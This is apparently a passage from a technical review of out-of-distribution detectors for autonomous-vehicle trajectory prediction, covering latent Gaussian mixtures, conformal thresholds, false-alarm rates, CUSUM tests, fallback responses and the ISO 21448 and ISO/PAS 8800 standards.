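| Latent Gaussian mixture | latent features | fit a mixture to stored features | 0.05 ms | 56.8% on Shifts; 74–76% on nuPlan |
| Gradient of past forecast | first half of the track, scene and observed second half | train a new decoder | 3–4 ms in a simulator; a second encoder pass | 71.0% on Shifts; 70–79% on Argoverse, direction unclear |
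| Kernel density, support vector machine | latent features | fit to stored features | too slow for De Vita and colleagues' online test | 53–71% on Argoverse |
| Isolation forest | latent features | build random trees | no timing reported | 53–65% on Argoverse |
| Nearest neighbours | latent features | none, but store the training vectors | grows with the training set | 75–76% on nuPlan |
| REDOUBT | planner's latent features and path confidence | train a flow network | 3.1–10.8 ms | 82–85% on nuPlan; 78–83% from density alone |
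| Evidential predictor | latent features inside the predictor | train the predictor with the evidential part | one pass through the predictor | no direct comparison with the mixture |
| Ensemble entropy | forecasts of several predictors | train every predictor | three predictors in Distelzweig and colleagues' tests | correlation of 0.28 with error on nuScenes |

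## Setting an alarm and acting on it

Wiederer and colleagues do not set an alarm threshold for any of their scores, and they leave open, in the last sentence of their paper, how a planner could use the scores.

### A threshold from familiar scores

The usual way to set a threshold is to collect scores from familiar drives and choose a value that only a small share of the scores exceed. These drives should be separate from those used to fit the mixture. The mixture fits its training vectors slightly better than new ones, so a threshold based on the training vectors would be too low.

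Conformal prediction, a family of methods for turning scores into decisions with a stated error rate, gives the exact position. For $N$ held-out scores and a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

With 999 scores and a rate of 1%, $k$ is 990. A new score from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only the top ten are above the threshold, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores, which is useful for the latent Gaussian mixture detector (lGMM) because its scores have no natural scale.

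The 1% rate is an average over all the held-out sets one could have collected. With 999 independent scores, the true rate for a single set has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so 0.5% or 1.5% would not be surprising. Scores from vehicles on the same street at the same moment are not independent, which makes the rate even less certain.

The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, all the held-out drives took place outside the rush hour, and dense traffic raises the average score by half a standard deviation. The false-alarm rate in the rush hour is then 3.4% instead of 1%. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026), which studies OOD scores for learned models of controlled systems, adds that the guarantee does not necessarily hold after a change in the policy that controls the system. This matters here because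 a vehicle that brakes at every alarm will change how the drivers behind it behave, so installing the alarm can change the scores.

Feedback can't be used to keep the threshold of an OOD alarm up to date, because nothing that happens later reveals whether a scene was OOD. The uncertainty intervals around predicted paths can be corrected this way, since the true paths are observed later. *CUQDS*, by Huang, He and Miao, updates these intervals after every prediction, widening them if the true paths have fallen outside them too often and narrowing them if this has happened too rarely. A developer could instead adjust the alarm threshold so that 1% of all scores always exceed it, but after the vehicle entered a new city, the threshold would rise until alarms were as rare as before, even if many more scenes were unfamiliar.

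### One per cent, many times over

A false-alarm rate of 1% applies to every score, so even this low rate produces frequent false alarms. In a scene with 20 independent road users, each round of scoring has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm ($1-0.99^{20}$), and the vehicle repeats the test several times a second. At five times a second, a single road user receives 300 scores a minute, of which three are false alarms on average. With 20 road users, the average is 60 false alarms a minute.

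With 20 road users in view, each scored five times a second, limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a rate of one in 360,000 scores. Such a threshold is hard to set from data because the smallest rate the formula allows is $1/(N+1)$. Using one score from each of the 27,036 familiar scenes in the Shifts development set gives a rate of one in 27,037, or one false alarm every 90 minutes for a single road user. A stricter threshold requires either more data or an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, where there are few scores to check it against.

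Real scores are correlated, which helps a little. Wiederer and colleagues use 25 past positions, so two successive scores for the same vehicle share 24 of them. This overlap doesn't change the average number of scores above the threshold, but it makes them cluster. If a typical cluster lasts two seconds, it contains ten high scores, and three false alarms a minute become one episode every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Scores for neighbouring road users are correlated too. If each of 20 road users exceeds the threshold 1% of the time, the chance that at least one exceeds it at a given moment ranges from 1%, if they always exceed it together, to 20%, if no two ever exceed it at once.

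A developer can avoid guessing at these correlations by calibrating the threshold on the quantity that triggers the alarm. If the planner reacts to the highest score in the scene, the threshold should be a quantile of the highest scores in the held-out scenes. Crowded scenes would still cause more false alarms because their highest scores are higher. If scores were independent, a threshold that each road user exceeds 0.05% of the time would give a false alarm in 0.15% of scenes with three road users and 2% of scenes with 40. Separate thresholds for quiet and crowded scenes would even out these rates.

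The same approach can handle repeated tests over time. Standard conformal prediction covers a single test, but *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adapts it to a monitor that runs at every step, using whole recorded trajectories for calibration. A simple version for the mixture would keep only the highest score from each held-out drive. With 99 drives, if the threshold is the highest of these 99 scores, a new drive in familiar conditions has a 1% chance of any false alarm. The drives must be independent samples from the same distribution, which depends on the surroundings and the controller used. With a threshold this strict, the detector may miss nearly everything it should catch.

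### Which road users matter

Testing only the road users who can affect the vehicle's plan avoids many of the false alarms that come from testing everyone. If four out of 20 can affect it, the chance of a false alarm per round of scores falls from 18% to 4%.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, think a monitor should ignore prediction errors that do no harm. In their example, the predictor expects a car to stay in its lane. The forecast is equally wrong whichever way the car turns, but it is dangerous only if the car turns into the automated vehicle's lane.

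Their monitor samples $M$ possible futures from the predictor and computes the planner's cost for each, which may, for example, increase as the car gets closer to others. When the predicted time arrives, the monitor computes the cost of what actually happened and raises an alarm if it is at least as high as all but $n$ of the sampled costs. The planner needs the samples anyway, so the check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

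Farid and colleagues call the actual cost an anomaly if it lies in the top share $p$ of the predicted distribution, and they prove that the probability of an alarm without an anomaly is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}.$$

With $p=5\%$, $n=0$ and 60 samples, this bound is $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6%. The bound on missed anomalies is 100% minus that, or 95.4%, so the theory can guarantee a low rate for only one of the two errors. Farid and colleagues attribute this to their proof and report that both rates were low in their experiments.

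The 4.6% figure is a poor guide to how often the alarm would sound on the road. Even with a perfect predictor, 5% of the actual costs would fall in the top 5%, and the definition counts all of these as real anomalies.

This monitor has to wait for the road users to move, but the idea of relevance could also be used to filter road users before the mixture scores them. Filtering by predicted paths would be risky, because those paths may be wrong for an unfamiliar road user. It is safer to keep everyone who could physically reach the vehicle's planned course. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 45 metres in three seconds, so in dense traffic this filter will remove fewer road users than one would like. The same filter should be applied to the held-out scores before setting the threshold.

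### Adding up evidence over time

A single high score may be chance, but a run of fairly high scores is more convincing. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard test for detecting that a stream of numbers has changed. Let $f$ be the density of the numbers before the change and $g$ their density afterwards. For each new number $x_t$, the test updates

$$W_t=\max\!\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\log\frac{g(x_t)}{f(x_t)}\right),\qquad W_0=0,$$

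and raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a limit $b$. Numbers that are more probable after the change increase the sum, and ordinary numbers reduce it. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not delay the alarm later.

Suppose the numbers are normal with variance 1, and their mean changes from 0 to 1 after the third number. The evidence from each number is then $x_t-0.5$.

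| Number | Evidence | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

With a limit of 3, the alarm comes at the fourth number after the change. None of these numbers reaches 2.33, the threshold that would give a 1% false-alarm rate for single numbers.

If successive numbers are independent, a limit of $b$ gives an average time to a false alarm of at least $e^b$ steps. A limit of 3 guarantees only 20 steps. To average one false alarm an hour at five numbers a second, we need 18,000 steps and a limit of 9.8. The average delay is roughly $b$ divided by the average evidence per number after the change, which is 0.5 here, so the delay would be about 20 steps, or four seconds. Reducing false alarms to one in ten hours raises the limit to 12.1 and the delay to 4.8 seconds. The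 method's main attraction is that making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than a second of delay.

Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply CUSUM to the displacement errors of two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, on city traffic from ApolloScape and nuScenes and motorway traffic from NGSIM. They too fit Gaussian mixtures, but to the error sizes, with one mixture for familiar traffic and another for shifted traffic.

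For GRIP++ on ApolloScape, all methods were set to the same average time to a false alarm. CUSUM took three samples to detect the shift when it had both mixtures, five when it had only the mean and variance of the shifted errors, and eight when it had only the means and variances of both the shifted and unshifted errors. Two simpler tests took 15 and 50 samples.

Someone who knows nothing about the shifted errors can assume that the whole distribution moves up by some amount $\kappa$. For normal distributions, the evidence after the change is positive on average only if the true shift is larger than $\kappa/2$, so it is better to underestimate the shift than to overestimate it. Guo and colleagues found the same in their data, where the true shift was 2.5 and the test worked with $\kappa=1$ but failed with $\kappa=5$ and $\kappa=10$.

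Their artificial shifts move one position in a vehicle's recorded past by a small, physically plausible amount, using a method designed to worsen the forecast. On ApolloScape, this raised the ADE of GRIP++ from 1.68 to 4.15 metres. A test that monitors errors should do well on such shifts, but these results don't show how well it would do in a new city where errors grow by a fifth.

The delays also exclude the time needed to observe the true motion. The full error of a five-second forecast can't be computed until five seconds after the forecast. Measuring the error over only the first half second would shorten the wait, but errors over such a short time are small and may hardly change.

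### When the errors come in two kinds

Traffic becomes easier to predict as a vehicle drives from a city centre to an airport, so a single error distribution fits neither part of the trip well. In 2025, Guo and Su therefore extended CUSUM to use a Gaussian mixture with two components, one for a low-error mode and one for a high-error mode. The high-error mode accounts for 6% of GRIP++'s errors on the NGSIM motorways and 42% of FQA's errors on ApolloScape. For each new error, the test selects the more probable mode and compares the error with that mode's density, using a separate running sum and limit for each mode.

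They measured the delay on simulated sequences with four patterns of switching between the modes, averaging over 5,000 runs.

| Switching between modes | Delay, ordinary CUSUM | Delay, mode-aware CUSUM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 12.3 steps | 11.8 steps | 4% |
| Depends on the previous mode | 18.7 steps | 11.2 steps | 40% |
| Arbitrary | 17.2 steps | 12.0 steps | 30% |
| Independent at each step | 13.8 steps | 12.9 steps | 7% |

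(Guo and Su print 14.6% for the last row, which does not follow from the two delays.)

The false-alarm figures are less encouraging. In the second row, the average time to a false alarm for one monitored vehicle was about 1,200 steps with ordinary CUSUM and 2,200 with the mode-aware version, or about four and seven minutes at five steps a second. In another experiment, the detection delay rose from 8.2 steps with full knowledge of the shifted errors to 12.4 with none, while the false-alarm rate stayed near 0.035. Guo and Su define this rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, so 0.035 would mean a false alarm about every 29 steps, or six seconds. They may have used a different definition in that experiment, and a developer would have to find out before choosing a limit.

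The test also has a weakness, because it picks the mode using the same error it is about to test. It will usually attribute a suspiciously large error to difficult traffic, where large errors are normal, so it could overlook a vehicle that suddenly becomes hard to predict on an easy road.

Guo and Su (2026) account for the relation between successive errors. They compare pairs of successive errors with the pairs in familiar data, in blocks of 50, and add up the differences as CUSUM does. They report delays 15% to 35% shorter than those of the earlier tests. For normally distributed errors, the average delay was 17.5 steps, which is odd because the algorithm as printed can raise an alarm only at the end of a block. The sliding window they mention in a footnote may explain this.

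Every method in that comparison, including the baseline labelled lGMM, receives only the prediction errors, so the results are not evidence about a mixture fitted to latent features.

### Using the mixture's scores in the same test

CUSUM could use the latent Gaussian mixture detector's score instead of the prediction error. The score would be available immediately, while the prediction error can only be computed after road users move. Neither study by Guo and Su tests this substitution, nor does the 2024 paper.

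Whether the running sum would help depends on the size of the shift. On Shifts, if the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the average score in the new cities is only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than in Moscow. Each score then adds about 0.03 to the sum on average, so with a limit of 9.8 the alarm would take more than 330 scores, or over a minute. Few vehicles stay in view that long. Pooling the scores of all vehicles would be faster, but it would only show that the self-driving vehicle is in a new city, which its positioning system can already detect.

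The alarm would come sooner for a single very strange vehicle. If its scores were three standard deviations above the average, and the test assumed a shift of that size, each score would add about 4.5 to the running total. The alarm would then come after about three scores, or 0.6 seconds.

The formula for false alarms assumes that successive scores are independent, but they are not. Suppose the test assumes a shift of one standard deviation, and a familiar vehicle's score stays two standard deviations above the average because its situation hardly changes. Each score adds 1.5 to the sum, which passes the alarm threshold of 9.8 after seven scores, or 1.4 seconds, even though the seven scores are really a single piece of evidence. About one familiar vehicle in 44 scores at least two standard deviations above the average, so the test would produce far more than one false alarm an hour.

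It would be better to choose the limit by replaying complete familiar drives and counting the alarms per hour than by using the formula. The count accounts for the correlation between scores and for vehicles that enter and leave the sensors' view. Another option is to use only scores that are five seconds apart, which share no past positions, but then collecting even three scores takes at least ten seconds.

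The test also assumes that unfamiliar vehicles have higher scores. Some may instead have unusually low scores because their features lie too close to the centre of a component. A second sum that accumulates evidence for low scores could detect these vehicles, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### What the vehicle should do

With a detector this weak, most alarms in ordinary traffic would be false, so the response to an alarm should do little harm when nothing is wrong. Sudden braking is too risky, as in Guo and colleagues' example of a vehicle that brakes hard because of a wrong forecast and gets hit from behind.

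Driving more cautiously is the mildest response. The planner might slow down slightly, leave more room for the road user in question, or treat its forecast of that road user as less certain. It can become more cautious gradually as the score rises, without a threshold, so a slightly high score delays the car only a little.

How much an alarm would help depends on how early the score rises. De Vita and colleagues measured their gradient-based score one second before each simulated collision. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h that would hit a stationary obstacle in one second is 13.9 metres away from it. The vehicle needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so it can just avoid the collision. If the score is computed five times a second and the vehicle waits 0.2 seconds for the next one before braking, it hits the obstacle at about 14 km/h. One second of warning is therefore useful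 only if the vehicle brakes hard, and it leaves almost no time to confirm the alarm. The driving policy in their experiment did not react to the score, so the experiment doesn't show how many collisions a warning would prevent.

A stronger response is to switch to a fallback plan, such as stopping at the side of the road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* presents a method that guarantees safety if perception was reliable at every step before the switch. The guarantee therefore depends on the monitor, since a late alarm breaks this condition.

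The fallback also has to suit the situation. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, which works out a fallback while the vehicle is moving and uses a model that processes images and text to propose places to go. The paper compares FORTRESS with two adapted methods in the CARLA simulator. All three used the same path planner, so that the comparison would be about how they chose goals and handled danger. The test begins after the decision to use a fallback, so it doesn't show whether an OOD score can make that decision.

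The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a different kind of switch, by Musau and colleagues. The switch computes which states the vehicle could reach in the near future and passes control to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. It would be sensible to use this check alongside the mixture, because it can react to danger in a familiar scene.

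*AutoAgent0* (2026) runs in closed loop, meaning that its decisions change what happens next. If none of the planner's normal proposals passes a check, the system looks for a recovery manoeuvre, verifies it before executing it, and monitors it so that it can interrupt it. If no acceptable path exists, the vehicle brakes conservatively, even if the braking would not pass the same check. The trigger is a test of the proposed paths rather than an OOD score, so this too is only indirect evidence for connecting the mixture to a planner.

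A simple, direct test would be to run the same planner in a simulator with no alarm, with the mixture's alarm, and with an alarm that goes off equally often but at random, then compare collisions and travel times. Slowing down now and then may prevent some collisions no matter when it happens, so the mixture's alarm would have to do better than the random one.

Remote help is too slow for a warning that comes a second before a collision, but it could work for a vehicle that has already slowed down or stopped. The cost would depend on how often false alarms occur. If each of 1,000 vehicles mistakenly called for help once an hour, and each call took 30 seconds, about eight operators would be busy with false alarms at any time. Guo and colleagues suggest handing control back to a human driver, but their experiments don't test what happens after the alarm.

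A weak detector is best suited to recording unusual scenes for retraining. False alarms go unnoticed in the vehicle, the detector doesn't have to respond quickly, and the score only has to make unfamiliar scenes more common among the recordings than they are on the road. Farid and colleagues applied their monitor to a similar task, finding interesting scenarios in unlabelled driving logs. The mixture could be tested by checking whether a predictor retrained on its highest-scoring scenes improves more than one retrained on the same number of random scenes. After retraining, the mixture will have to be refitted and will need a new threshold.

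### What safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. A typical example is a wrong forecast in a situation missing from the training data. Developers following the standard reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios and keep looking for new ones after the vehicles are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the whole life of AI in road vehicles, from the choice of training data to monitoring in use. Neither document prescribes a particular OOD detector or a minimum AUROC, but developers have to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

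The mixture could help find new scenarios even at its present accuracy, because people would review the recordings before anything changed in the vehicles. Using it as a safety measure during driving is much harder to justify. The developer would need to show what share of the dangerous forecasts it catches early enough for the vehicle to respond, how many false alarms it raises per hour of driving, and that the response to a false alarm does not create a new hazard.
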